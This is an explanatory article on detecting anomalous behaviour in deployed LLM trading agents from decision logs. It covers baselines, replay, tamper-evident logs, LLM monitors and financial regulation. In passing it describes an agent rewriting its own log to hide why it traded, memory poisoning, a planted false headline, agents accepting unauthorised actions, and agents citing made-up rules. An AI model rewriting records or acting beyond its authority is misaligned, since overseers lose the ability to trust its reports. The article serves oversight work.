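# Behavioural anomaly detection for deployed LLM agents using decision logs

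## What a decision log is and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit an expected pattern. Card companies use it to spot stolen cards, and security teams use it to spot network intruders. Behavioural anomaly detection for LLM agents applies it to the agents' decisions. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and carries it out through tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a brokerage account. Its decision log is the stored record of what the agent read, what it wrote while reasoning, what it did and what happened next. A detector is any method that searches such a log and gives the behaviour in it an anomaly score or a verdict.

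The need is easiest to see in trading, where large numbers of agents already handle real money. In late September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version of the tool, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. People cannot read records at that rate. Even a much smaller deployment produces too many to read. DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day cryptocurrency trading event in early 2026, ran 3,505 agents with their users' own money and logged 7.5 million turns. A reviewer reading one turn a minute, eight hours a day, would need about sixty years of working days to finish.

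### One turn of a trading agent

A turn is one pass through the agent's loop. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that DX Terminal Pro used. The system polled each agent 12 to 15 times an hour. At each poll, software around the model compiled a prompt from the user's settings and written strategy, current market data, the agent's holdings, its recent actions, its memory and the time. The model then reasoned in text and finished with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Separate checks rejected the call if it was malformed, exceeded the agent's balance or broke a limit. A call that passed went to the blockchain for settlement.

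The log entry for each turn contained the prompt, the model's response, its reasoning, the tool call, a snapshot of the portfolio, the result of the checks and the outcome on the blockchain. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an action. Many agents also attach a rationale, a short justification for others to read. A trajectory is the ordered steps of one run, from task to outcome.

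An invented trade from *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a log entry looks like. The agent in the example trades Nvidia stock (ticker NVDA). On Day 1 the headline "NVDA upgraded" appears in its news feed, and the agent stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3. On Day 5 the agent's loop runs again, the model receives the stored belief and the latest prices, and the agent decides to buy 1,000 more. The order passes a check against the agent's share limit, the head of the trading desk approves it, and the broker fills most of it.

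| Part of the log entry | Content for the Day 5 order |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Headline "NVDA upgraded", from news feed N, received on Day 1; Nvidia prices up to Day 5 |
| Memory | Belief "NVDA outlook positive", written on Day 1 |
| Model | Model, version, prompt template and sampling settings in force on Day 5 |
| Rationale | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence |
| Action | Buy 1,000 NVDA |
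| Checks | Within the 3,000-share limit; approved by the desk head |
| Result | 800 of 1,000 shares filled, according to the broker |

The order looks sound, but it is based on a false headline that the supposed news source never published. The first outward sign of trouble is a loss on Day 9.

The main reason to log more than the filled order is that the order alone doesn't reveal the headline. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agent logs as semi-structured. Some parts have a fixed form, such as model identifiers and the links between steps, and others are free text, such as retrieved documents and the model's own messages. Ordinary statistics work for order sizes and times, but a rationale needs a detector that can handle language. That detector is often an LLM monitor, a second language model that reads the first one's log.

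### Three kinds of anomaly

The usual classification of anomalies into three kinds comes from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey that covered fraud, network intrusion, medicine and other fields. Researchers still use it, for example in *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose detectors for time series.

A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from all the others. If an agent has never bought more than 2,000 shares at once and then orders 200,000, the size alone is enough to flag the order.

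A contextual anomaly is unusual only in the circumstances in which it occurs. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week, except at Christmas, when she spends $1,000. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be anomalous. They call the amount a behavioural attribute and the date a contextual one. Similarly, it is ordinary for a trading agent to sell a whole position minutes after a profit warning, but the same sale is a contextual anomaly on a day with no news, no price movement and no new instruction from the user. To catch it, a detector needs the news, the prices and the instructions as well as the trade, and someone has to decide beforehand which of these count as context. That choice is easy in the shopping example but much harder for an LLM agent, because anything the agent reads may affect what it does.

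A collective anomaly is a group of related observations that is unusual as a group, though each observation may be ordinary on its own. One occurred in DX Terminal Pro during testing before its launch. The market periodically eliminated a token and compensated the holders in proportion to their stakes. When the price of a token named DOGPANTS crashed during an elimination, the agents issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours. It is ordinary for an agent to sell a collapsing token, but thousands of such sales when holders were due a payout suggested that the agents shared a misunderstanding. Barton and colleagues traced it to the prompt, which had not explained the payout, and added an explanation.

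A detector for one kind of anomaly may miss the others. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020), a survey of methods for single streams of measurements, reports that some approaches that find point anomalies miss contextual and collective ones altogether. Chandola and colleagues had already observed that most research on algorithms dealt with simple point anomalies, while the interesting cases in most applications were more complex. This mismatch is probably worse for trading agents, because a plain cap on order size will stop the 200,000-share order without any statistics, and much of what remains for a detector to find is contextual or collective.

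### Learning from normal runs and learning from labelled faults

One way to decide what counts as unusual is to learn a baseline, a description of normal behaviour, from past runs, and then score new behaviour by how far it departs from that baseline. This requires no examples of failure, so it can in principle catch a failure that nobody foresaw, but it does require that the past runs were mostly sound. Chandola and colleagues distinguish methods that train on data labelled as normal from methods that take unlabelled data and assume that anomalies are rare. They note that the second group produces many false alarms when that assumption is wrong.

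The alternative is to train the detector on labelled examples of both sound and faulty behaviour, so that it learns what particular faults look like. Good labels are hard to get because faults are rare, experts have to identify them by hand, and new types appear that have no existing examples, so researchers often create faults artificially.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents on a large scale in *TrajAD*. They started from successful trajectories in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. At a chosen step they inserted an error, such as a flawed thought, a wrong tool parameter or a pointless loop, and had a language model continue the run from there. Because they had placed the error themselves, they knew its label and exact step without human annotation. The resulting dataset, TrajBench, holds 63,484 trajectories, half of them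 faulty. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

Those checks support the labels but do not show that the inserted faults resemble those of live agents. A detector trained on these faults learns mainly the errors that its makers thought to insert. A baseline instead flags anything new, including a lot that is harmless.

### Why an anomaly is not the same as a fault

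Suppose an agent has only traded technology shares, and its user tells it to move everything into government bonds. The agent sells all its shares and buys bonds for the first time. This is an extreme anomaly by almost any baseline, but it is also what the user asked for. A reviewer would clear the alert, and the new pattern would then become part of the baseline.

Harmful behaviour can also look ordinary. The false Nvidia headline led to an order of unremarkable size, with a sensible rationale, inside its limit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a later study of two fleets of agents, provides a less contrived example. One fleet traded mostly simulated money at live prices, and the study sorted 6,400 of its closed positions into six groups by market volatility at entry. Median leverage was five in every group, meaning that the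 typical position was worth five times the money behind it. The share of positions that ended in liquidation, a forced closure after heavy losses, was 0.7% in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. A baseline drawn from this fleet would treat fivefold leverage in a volatile market as normal, so an agent that prudently cut its leverage would stand out.

Because anomalies and faults only partly overlap, a detector needs two measures of success: precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of true problems that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only the most obvious problems may have high precision but poor recall. The number of alerts depends on the flagging budget, which is the share of decisions that reviewers can examine. Many detectors rank decisions by score, and reviewers work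 down from the top until they reach the budget.

Barton and colleagues made one such list by scoring orders that the agents had already written for their risk of liquidation and flagging the top tenth. The flagged orders included 71 of the 205 that ended in liquidation, a recall of about 35%. A random tenth would have included only about 20. Precision was 11.1%, so roughly eight in nine flagged orders ended without liquidation. The list was a reasonable guide to where a reviewer should look first, but weak evidence against any single order.

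Low precision is hard to avoid when problems are rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of faulty orders and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On a test set that is half faulty, like TrajBench, about 95% of its alerts would be correct. If only 3.2% of orders were faulty, which was the rate of liquidation in the fleet, only about 37% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. At 30 million transactions a day, a false alarm on one in a hundred would mean about 300,000 mistaken alerts daily.

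### Testing, limits and diagnosis

Anomaly detection is one of several safeguards around an agent. Another is testing before release, which examines how the agent behaves in situations that its developers choose. Before DX Terminal Pro went live, its developers revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks and compared versions by rerunning the agent on stored inputs from 3,000 scenarios. At first, 57% of sell decisions cited trading rules that the agents had made up, such as a "Hierarchy rule #2", and changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%. Anomaly detection using a baseline learned from the early runs might well have missed the problem, because a fault present in more than half of sell decisions would be part of the normal pattern. However, testing cannot cover market conditions or user instructions that arrive only after launch.

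Hard limits block any order that violates them, whatever the reason for the order. DX Terminal Pro enforced a maximum trade size, a list of permitted tokens and a bound on how far the price could slip before settlement, all outside the model, so the model's reasoning could not override them. Robinhood gives each agent a separate account, lets users cap how much it trades at a time and offers the option of approving each transaction. These limits act before money moves and do not require a definition of normal behaviour, but they cannot detect anomalies within the permitted range, which is where the Nvidia order fell.

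Diagnosis begins once someone knows that something has gone wrong. As Ren and colleagues describe it, a review of the Nvidia trade would start from the Day 9 loss, trace the log back to the false headline, and then trace it forward to the two purchases that relied on that headline, leaving out an unrelated bond trade on Day 4. Anomaly detection uses the same log but has no known loss to start from. To help here, it would have to flag something odd by Day 5, while the second purchase could still be stopped, perhaps a headline that appeared in no other feed.

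## What the log must record and how far it can be trusted

A detector could have flagged the false Nvidia headline by Day 5 only if the log held the headline, the name of its feed and the time it arrived. Whether a log holds such details depends partly on where the recording happens. Developers can build the recorder into the agent's own software or place it between the agent and its tools.

### Recording inside the agent and at the gateway

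Instrumentation is recording built into the software. Engineers wrap the functions that call the model or a tool in code that writes a span for every call. A span records one operation's start and finish, its inputs and outputs, and an identifier that links it to the operation that triggered it. On Day 5, one span would cover the agent's whole turn, with smaller spans under it for the memory lookup, the call to the model and the order. A reviewer can follow the identifiers from the order back to what the model read.

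OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, includes conventions for the spans of agents and tools, so one program can read logs from agents built in different ways. Ren and colleagues note that these conventions were still in development in 2026 and have no fields specific to finance. A trading firm would have to add, for example, the intent behind an order and the as-of time of each input (when the information was current). Ren and colleagues also cite a benchmark, TelemetrySuffBench, on which logs shaped by current conventions were far better for detecting that an agent had failed than for locating where the failure began.

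Interception requires no changes to the agent's software. Every tool call passes through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that copies each request and reply. AgentSight works at a lower level, using probes in the operating system and at the point where traffic is encrypted. It captures the agent's exchanges with its model and the agent's effects on the machine.

Instrumentation misses any action taken by code that nobody wrapped. If an agent writes a script and the script places an order, there may be no span for that order. A gateway would record the order if it passed through, but not the stored belief behind it. If several agents share a gateway, someone also has to work out which agent placed the order. Wang and colleagues compared 16 approaches to logging and found that most relied on instrumentation and only a few combined it with interception. A firm that has both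 can check one against the other. An order in the gateway's record without a matching span came from code that nobody instrumented, or from something other than the agent.

The same comparison found that logs usually contained inputs and outputs, but less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. Such gaps are hard to fill later. One tool, Watson, uses a language model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Because this reconstruction is another model's guess, a detector that scored it would not really be scoring the agent.

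### Ten signals and a test for one decision

Ren and colleagues list ten signals that a firm should record about a trading agent. The table ranks them by how often published studies record them, from most to least.

| Signal | What a reviewer learns from it | In the Nvidia trade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated reason, and how sure it claimed to be | "Upgrade signals upside", 90% confidence |
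| Time-stamped inputs | What the agent read, from which source and when | The headline, its feed and its arrival time |
| Model version and configuration | Which model, prompt and settings were running | The versions behind the Day 3 and Day 5 orders |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed on a belief or a task | An analyst agent's message to a trader agent, if the desk used both |
| Evaluation over time | Whether confidence matched later results | Past calls at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
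| State and memory | When a belief entered memory, and which decisions used it | A belief written on Day 1 and read on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The reason, limit check and authorisation behind an order | The Day 5 order, tied to the belief and the share limit |
| Human intervention | Who approved, changed or stopped an order | The desk head's approval |
| External records | What an exchange, broker or blockchain shows | The broker's statement of the shares held |
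| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent decides the same way again | The Day 5 decision, rerun with and without the headline |

The signals at the top of the list are the easiest to capture because the model already produces its reasoning as text. Each of the last four appears in only a few studies, and many studies record none of the ten. A detector could flag oversized orders without most of the ten signals, but it would need them to flag contextual anomalies.

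Ren and colleagues use five of the ten signals to test whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision without relying on the agent's narrative. The five are time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and NextFund, a platform that tracks agents' portfolios, both recorded inputs, reasoning and order links. FinAbstain, which lets an agent decline to make a forecast when evidence is thin, recorded inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person. Authority-Inference Separation, a design for controlling what an agent may trade, recorded order links, approvals and the version of the policy in force.

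The survey treats its codes as provisional. One person assigned them, often from summaries of papers, and the rules were strict, so a study that only named its model got no credit for recording the model version. More importantly, the survey covers published research, and operators may keep more records than researchers report. For example, the survey does not include DX Terminal Pro, which logged every turn from prompt to settlement.

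The five elements also leave out changes to memory, even though the Nvidia example depends heavily on a stored belief. A complete copy of the Day 5 prompt would show that the agent held a positive view of Nvidia, but not necessarily that the view came from a headline four days earlier.

### From a false headline to an order

Ren and colleagues propose making that history visible by joining records with typed links, each labelled with the relationship between two records. In the Nvidia log, the stored belief would have a "derived from" link to the Day 1 headline. The orders on Day 3 and Day 5 would each have a "uses context" link to the belief, and the Day 5 fill would have a "validated by" link to the broker's confirmation. A reviewer could then trace either order back to the headline in two steps, or start from the headline and find both orders.

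Each link would also be labelled observed, declared or inferred. If the recording software saw the belief go into the Day 5 prompt, the link is observed. If the agent only stated that it had relied on the belief, the link is declared, and if someone worked out the connection afterwards, it is inferred. Even an observed link shows only that the belief was in the prompt, and the model might have bought the shares anyway because of the price. Rerunning the decision without the headline is one way to check, although agents do not always make the same decision even on identical inputs.

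Without a memory log, an investigator could trace the Day 5 order only to a sentence of unknown origin. *TradeTrap*, an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, suggests how much damage can build up undetected. Its researchers tampered with one component of a trading agent at a time, including its memory and its ledger of holdings. Poisoned memory persisted from one session to the next. In one test, tampering with the agent's state led to a 61% loss, which the ordinary risk controls did not stop. Some systems with several agents also copy beliefs from one agent to another, so a false headline could influence an agent that never read it. None of the designs in the survey recorded which later decisions had relied on which belief.

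### Which records to believe

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as an auditor ranks evidence about a company. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank lowest, as the equivalent of what auditors call management representation. The firm's internal records of orders, tool calls and memory rank above that, followed by the results of rerunning the agent on the same or altered inputs. Inspection of the model's internals, which requires open weights or access to its output probabilities, ranks higher still. External confirmation from an exchange, a broker or a blockchain ranks highest.

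The most trustworthy records tend to cover the least. A broker can confirm that 800 shares changed hands on Day 5 but has no information about the headline. The rationale is the weakest evidence in the Day 5 record, but it is the only field that gives a reason for the trade, so a detector that looks for unjustified trades has to use some weak evidence. The survey recommends that each stage of the investment process have at least one source of evidence that the agent does not control. For the headline, that source could be the news feed's archive. For the agent's holdings, it is the broker's statement, which shows 2,800 Nvidia shares where the agent's book shows 3,000 because the agent counted its second purchase as complete when 200 of the shares were never bought.

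An internal record keeps its place in the ranking only while the agent cannot change it. If the Nvidia agent could edit its own log, then after the loss on Day 9 it could replace the belief about the upgrade with a sounder reason for buying. A reviewer would find a consistent record with no sign of the edit, and reading it would be no better than asking the agent why it bought the shares. Ren and colleagues therefore class any record that an agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed. An agent could also erase the Day 1 entry without intending to deceive, while routinely condensing old notes to save space.

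### Making changes to the log visible

The operator can protect the log from the agent by having separate software write it and denying the agent permission to alter it, but the operator's own staff or anyone who breaks into the server could still change it. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that would expose later changes whoever made them. Each entry carries a sequence number, a digital signature and the hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record's contents, and in practice any change to the record produces a different hash. If someone altered the Day 1 entry, its hash would no longer match the copy stored in the next entry. If someone deleted the entry, the sequence would skip a number.

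Anyone holding the signing key could alter an entry and then recompute and re-sign everything after it, so it would help to keep copies of recent hashes somewhere else. A signature also does not show that an entry is true. The false headline would have entered the log correctly signed. Sharif's draft allows agents to sign their own entries, and such an entry is still the agent's own account, though the agent cannot quietly revise it later. The draft has categories for tool calls, payments and software changes, but operators would have to define a custom category to log reasoning or memory. It is also one author's working document, not an adopted standard, and is due to expire in October 2026.

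Another way to get independent evidence is to have something other than the agent create it. Ren and colleagues mention receipts signed by the service that receives an agent's request. Authority-Inference Separation takes a similar approach to permission to trade. The agent can only propose a trade in a fixed format. Ordinary software then checks the agent's identity, its limits and any approvals, and issues a one-time token for that exact trade. In tests with 36 unauthorised actions, an agent acting directly accepted all of them, and an agent with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20. The separated design accepted none, and it passed all eight legitimate trades. The test set was small. The resulting record also covers only permission, and the Day 5 order would presumably have received a token because it was within the limit and had the desk head's approval.

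### European rules

The EU's main rules for trading algorithms are in the *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), usually called MiFID II RTS 6. They have applied to investment firms since 2018. A firm must record every material change to its trading software, including who made it, who approved it and when. It must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, desk or client responsible.

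RTS 6 requires two kinds of monitoring. While a firm is sending orders, it must watch its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds of the event. According to the published text, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, both the trader in charge and either the risk management function or an independent control function must do this monitoring. Separately, the firm must run automated surveillance for market manipulation across all its orders. Those alerts can normally wait until the start of the next trading day. The surveillance system must be able to "replay" past orders and transactions, which here means playing back the data rather than rerunning the agent. Every year the firm must check that the system still keeps false alarms and missed cases low.

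The five-second deadline favours simple calculations on orders over a slow reading of reasoning traces. Overnight surveillance would leave time for an LLM monitor to read the traces, but the regulation does not require that. It does require a firm to reconcile its trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, and to do so in real time when they supply real-time data. This reconciliation would have exposed the 200-share gap in the Nvidia agent's book. The monitoring rules would not obviously have exposed the headline, since the order was neither disorderly nor manipulative.

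The rules predate LLM agents and do not mention AI. In February 2026 the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA (2026), published a briefing, which it describes as non-binding, on how they apply to newer systems. ESMA considers trading algorithmic whenever a computer algorithm determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing or size, even if a person must authorise the order before it goes out. The desk head's approval would therefore not exempt the Nvidia order from the rules. They would not cover a program that only alerts a human trader to an opportunity, provided the execution is not algorithmic either.

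The briefing also makes a firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys or rents from others. Many agents run on models hosted by a vendor, who may update them without notice. ESMA expects firms to time-stamp, approve and record material changes. It lists a modified machine-learning component and a new data feed among the changes that may call for retesting, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that does not log the model version with each decision would struggle to tell when the agent changed.

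The EU AI Act imposes a more direct logging duty, but it probably does not cover trading agents. According to Ren and colleagues, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Banks and other financial firms store these logs with the records that financial law already makes them keep. But ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses. The list is reviewed every year, so this could change.

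### American rules and the gap for agents

The most specific US rule on log integrity is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which covers broker-dealers' electronic records. The SEC explains that firms once had to keep these records in storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since the 2022 amendments, they can instead use a system with an audit trail that lets them recreate the original of any modified or deleted record. That option would suit an agent's memory, which changes in normal use, as long as the system preserved each earlier version.

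FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a comparison of the old and new wording by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, shows another useful change. A recordkeeping system must now automatically check for completeness as well as accuracy. This helps because a missing entry can mislead a detector as badly as a false one. But the rule governs the firm's books, and as Ren and colleagues point out, it does not settle whether an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning count as records the firm must keep. A broker-dealer could therefore have a tamper-evident record of the Day 5 order but no record of the headline.

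FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 explicitly discusses agents. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, FINRA warns of agents that act beyond their user's authority or intent and expects firms to test and monitor agents under human oversight.

US bank regulators, by contrast, have for now excluded agents from their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011 on how banks should validate and monitor their models. The law firm Davis Polk quotes its statement that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance", because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In the meantime, agents still fall under the general expectations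 for risk management and governance, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm. Britain's broader model-risk principles already cover AI models that inform a bank's business decisions, and Canada's revised guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, covers AI explicitly.

None of the supervisory texts in Ren and colleagues' survey prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions. For now, each firm largely decides for itself whether to log the headline, the belief and the reasoning.

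## Defining normal behaviour for an agent that reacts to news

A complete log shows what an agent did, but judging whether that was unusual also requires an estimate of what the agent would normally have done in the same situation. Statisticians write this as p(action | context), the probability of each possible action given everything that could influence the choice. A contextual anomaly is an action with a low probability in its context.

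A trading agent's decisions depend on a large context. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 language models manage simulated portfolios at live prices. They treated each decision as a function of the agent's current observation (its holdings, the latest prices and recent news) and its memory of a fixed number of earlier observations. A deployed agent's decisions also depend on the user's instructions, the prompt and the model version.

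Prices and holdings are easy to compare from day to day because they are numbers, so a detector can group days with similar volatility. News is free text, and the exact set of headlines that an agent reads one morning will almost never recur. The log therefore holds only one action for nearly every context, which is too little to estimate a distribution. Suppose the agent sells half its Nvidia shares after a report that a large customer has cancelled an order. No other day in the log contains that report, so the log does not directly show whether selling half was typical. A detector has to use other evidence, or the operator has to rerun the agent in the same context to produce more decisions.

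### Turnover on a day of major news

Whether a detector flags an agent's behaviour as anomalous can depend on which past days it uses for comparison. In an invented example, an agent's daily turnover, the share of its portfolio that it trades in a day, averages 10% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On past days of major news, it averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 8 points. When another major story breaks, a detector can score the day's turnover by subtracting either average and dividing by the matching standard deviation. A turnover of 30% would score 5 using the overall figures, which is highly unusual, but 0 using the news-day figures.

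| Turnover on the day | Score against the plain baseline | Score against the news-day baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | (38 − 10) / 4 = 7 | (38 − 30) / 8 = 1 |
| 10% | (10 − 10) / 4 = 0 | (10 − 30) / 8 = −2.5 |

Turnover of 38% is an ordinary reaction to major news, but it looks extreme against the plain baseline. If the agent's turnover is only 10% on such a day, it has traded far less than it usually does after major news, and the plain baseline would not show this. The agent may have ignored the story, or its news feed may have failed. A detector that flags only excess activity would miss this case even with the news-day baseline, so large negative scores need to count as anomalies too.

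The score of −2.5 is calculated as if the news-day average and standard deviation were known accurately. If turnover follows a bell curve and the baseline draws on hundreds of news days, the agent would stray that far from its average on about one news day in 80. With only five comparable days, the average is uncertain, and allowing for that shrinks the score to about −2.3. The standard deviation is even less certain, because a measured value of 8 from five days is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5 to 23. Student's t-distribution, the usual correction for small samples, accounts for this and implies that a gap this large would arise by chance on about one news day in 12.

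The same correction widens the range of turnover that the detector should accept. With a large sample, 95% of news days should fall between about 14% and 46%. With a sample of five days, the range is about 6% to 54%, so turnover of 10% no longer falls outside it. Real turnover cannot drop below zero and occasionally jumps, so these ranges are probably only approximate.

A looser definition of major news would supply more days for comparison, but they would be less like the current day. Partial pooling is a compromise that blends the average from the most similar days with the average from a wider group, giving the most similar days more weight as they accumulate. If turnover averaged 22% across all days with company news, the blended expectation would lie between that and the 30% average for the most similar days. The 10% figure would then look less unusual, which would be misleading if the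 news feed had failed.

### How strongly agents respond to news

A separate baseline for news days is worth building only if the agent's behaviour depends on the news. Yu and colleagues tested whether it does over 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Each of their agents managed one portfolio of 15 US stocks and another of ten Polymarket contracts. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events and a contract's price reflects the event's estimated probability.

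In one test, Yu and colleagues recalculated each agent's returns as if it had held the positions it chose 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days earlier. If the agents were choosing at random, old decisions should do about as well as new ones. On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2% as the delay grew. For stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%. They conclude that the agents' decisions depend on current market signals.

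The Polymarket result gives that conclusion some support and the stock result little. Profit is also an indirect measure of responsiveness, because an agent can react strongly to news without profiting. As printed, the formula covers fewer days as the delay increases. At a 16-day delay, it compares about 18 days of returns with the full 50, which could explain part of the difference.

Yu and colleagues also had a language model read each day's reasoning trace and mark whether it mentioned the agent's holdings, past prices or news. News came up most often in both markets, followed by past prices. Agents cited news more on Polymarket and price trends more for stocks, and many traces cited several factors. These counts can help a developer choose what to include in an agent's context, but they rely on the agents' own explanations of their decisions.

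As technology shares rallied in late August, the agents' average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% of the portfolio within four trading days. On 10 October, when Tesla fell by more than 5% and Amazon and Nvidia by more than 4%, most of the agents moved money into cash. A baseline for cash holdings that ignored the market could have flagged much of the group on both occasions.

Even a good conditional baseline describes typical reactions, which may be unwise. On 13 October, most of the agents switched from No to Yes on a Polymarket contract about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, in response to two headlines that turned out to have little bearing on the question. The price barely moved, and the switch earned nothing. Four days later, when Ukraine's president visited the White House, most agents increased their Yes positions and the price rose. A detector trained on such days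 would probably score both reactions as normal, because each time the agents bought Yes after news that seemed relevant to a ceasefire.

### Choosing a baseline

Because no baseline can match the context exactly, each one substitutes something else for it. The table compares five.

| Baseline | What counts as normal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | What this agent usually does | Flags sound reactions to rare events |
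| Similar news | What this agent did after comparable news | Comparable days are few |
| Written mandate | What the user or firm told the agent to do | Vague instructions settle little |
| Other agents | What similar agents did with the same news | Agents can share a mistake |
| Replay | What this agent does when rerun on the same inputs | Any error in the inputs is repeated |

An agent's own history has the advantage of capturing its style. In *LiveTradeBench*, the agent running Llama 4 Scout consistently held more than 20% of its portfolio in cash, while the one running GPT-5 stayed below 10% except when risk was extremely high. A cash holding of just over 20% would therefore be unusual only for the GPT-5 agent. An operator who switches models also can't assume that the old history still applies.

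To compare reactions to similar news, a detector needs a way to measure similarity. One option is to sort headlines by event type. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of trading agents around earnings reports and bad news, uses categories such as analyst ratings, mergers, legal action and executive changes. It also labels whether the headlines report a new fact or only comment, repeat old news or recap a price move. This label is useful for a baseline because an agent has more reason to trade on a new fact than on a repeated one. The false Nvidia headline would count as an analyst rating that reports a new fact.

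The other option is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that related texts lie close together. A detector can find the 20 past headlines nearest to the new one and check what the agent did after each. This needs no fixed categories, but headlines with similar meanings don't always have similar effects on trading. An embedding may place "Nvidia upgraded" and "Nvidia downgraded" close together, even though the agent should respond to them with opposite trades. Sorting headlines by event type avoids some of these errors but groups small events with large ones. A detector could combine both methods by searching for similar headlines within the same event type and direction.

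Checking decisions against the written mandate requires no history, so it can catch a fault present from the first day, such as the made-up trading rules in the early tests of DX Terminal Pro. It works best when the instructions are numerical, because software can easily check a 5% limit on any one stock or a 25% cap on technology shares. An instruction to "be careful after bad news" doesn't specify how much selling is careful, and a detector that uses a language model to judge this may interpret the instruction differently from the user.

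Other agents are useful as a baseline because they faced the same news on the same day, but the ceasefire bets show the risk of relying on this comparison. On 13 October, an agent that kept its No position would have been the outlier.

Disagreement between baselines can help explain an anomaly. Suppose the agent with 10% turnover on the news day had been told the week before to trade no more than 12% of its portfolio in a day. Its turnover would still score −2.5 against its past news days, but a reviewer who compared the order with the mandate could clear the alert immediately.

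### Replaying a decision

Replay lets the operator estimate p(action | context) for a context that occurred only once. The operator gives the agent the recorded inputs many times, and the estimate is the share of runs in which the agent takes the logged action.

Suppose the operator reruns the Day 5 Nvidia decision 20 times, and the agent buys about 1,000 shares in 18 of them. The estimated probability of that purchase is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The purchase was therefore normal for this agent in this context, even if no earlier day resembled Day 5. The operator then removes the headline and the belief "NVDA outlook positive", which would otherwise carry the headline's message into the prompt, and runs the decision another 20 times. If the agent now buys in only four runs, the headline clearly affected its decision.

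A low match rate is harder to interpret. If the purchase recurred in only one of 20 runs, the original decision may have been a rare choice. The log may also have missed something the agent read, or the model may have changed since Day 5.

Agents vary widely in how often they make the same decision when given the same case. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran seven models more than 4,700 times on three constructed tasks: assessing suspicious transactions, checking proposed trades against portfolio limits and handling errors in financial data. Each task had 50 cases, and the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was zero. Frontier models gave the same decision in all eight runs on 50% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the task. This measure is strict, because one different answer counts as a failure for the whole case. However, so few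 runs can also overstate consistency. Khatchadourian notes that eight matches out of eight are compatible with a true match rate as low as 63%.

Repeatable decisions can still be wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, made identical decisions across repeated runs on 94% to 100% of cases but was right on only 20% to 42%. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the suspicious transactions and "modify" for 82% of the proposed trades. An agent like this would pass almost every replay check because its decisions depend little on the details of the case. Removing a headline might not change its decision even when the headline should matter.

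In July 2026, Khatchadourian (*DFAH-Bench*, 2026) ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 cases. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case. This measure gives credit for partial agreement, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Agreement was much lower on the steps behind the decisions, with only 45% to 52% of runs matching the most common sequence of tool calls, including their inputs and results.

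In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to pass the problem to a person. However, it searched the history of past fixes with one phrase in one run and a different phrase in the other two. One phrase returned nothing, and the other returned a record of 50 earlier cases. A detector that required every step to match would have raised an alert, even though the decision never changed. Comparing decisions, with some tolerance, is usually a more sensible baseline. For example, any purchase of 900 to 1,100 shares could count as a match.

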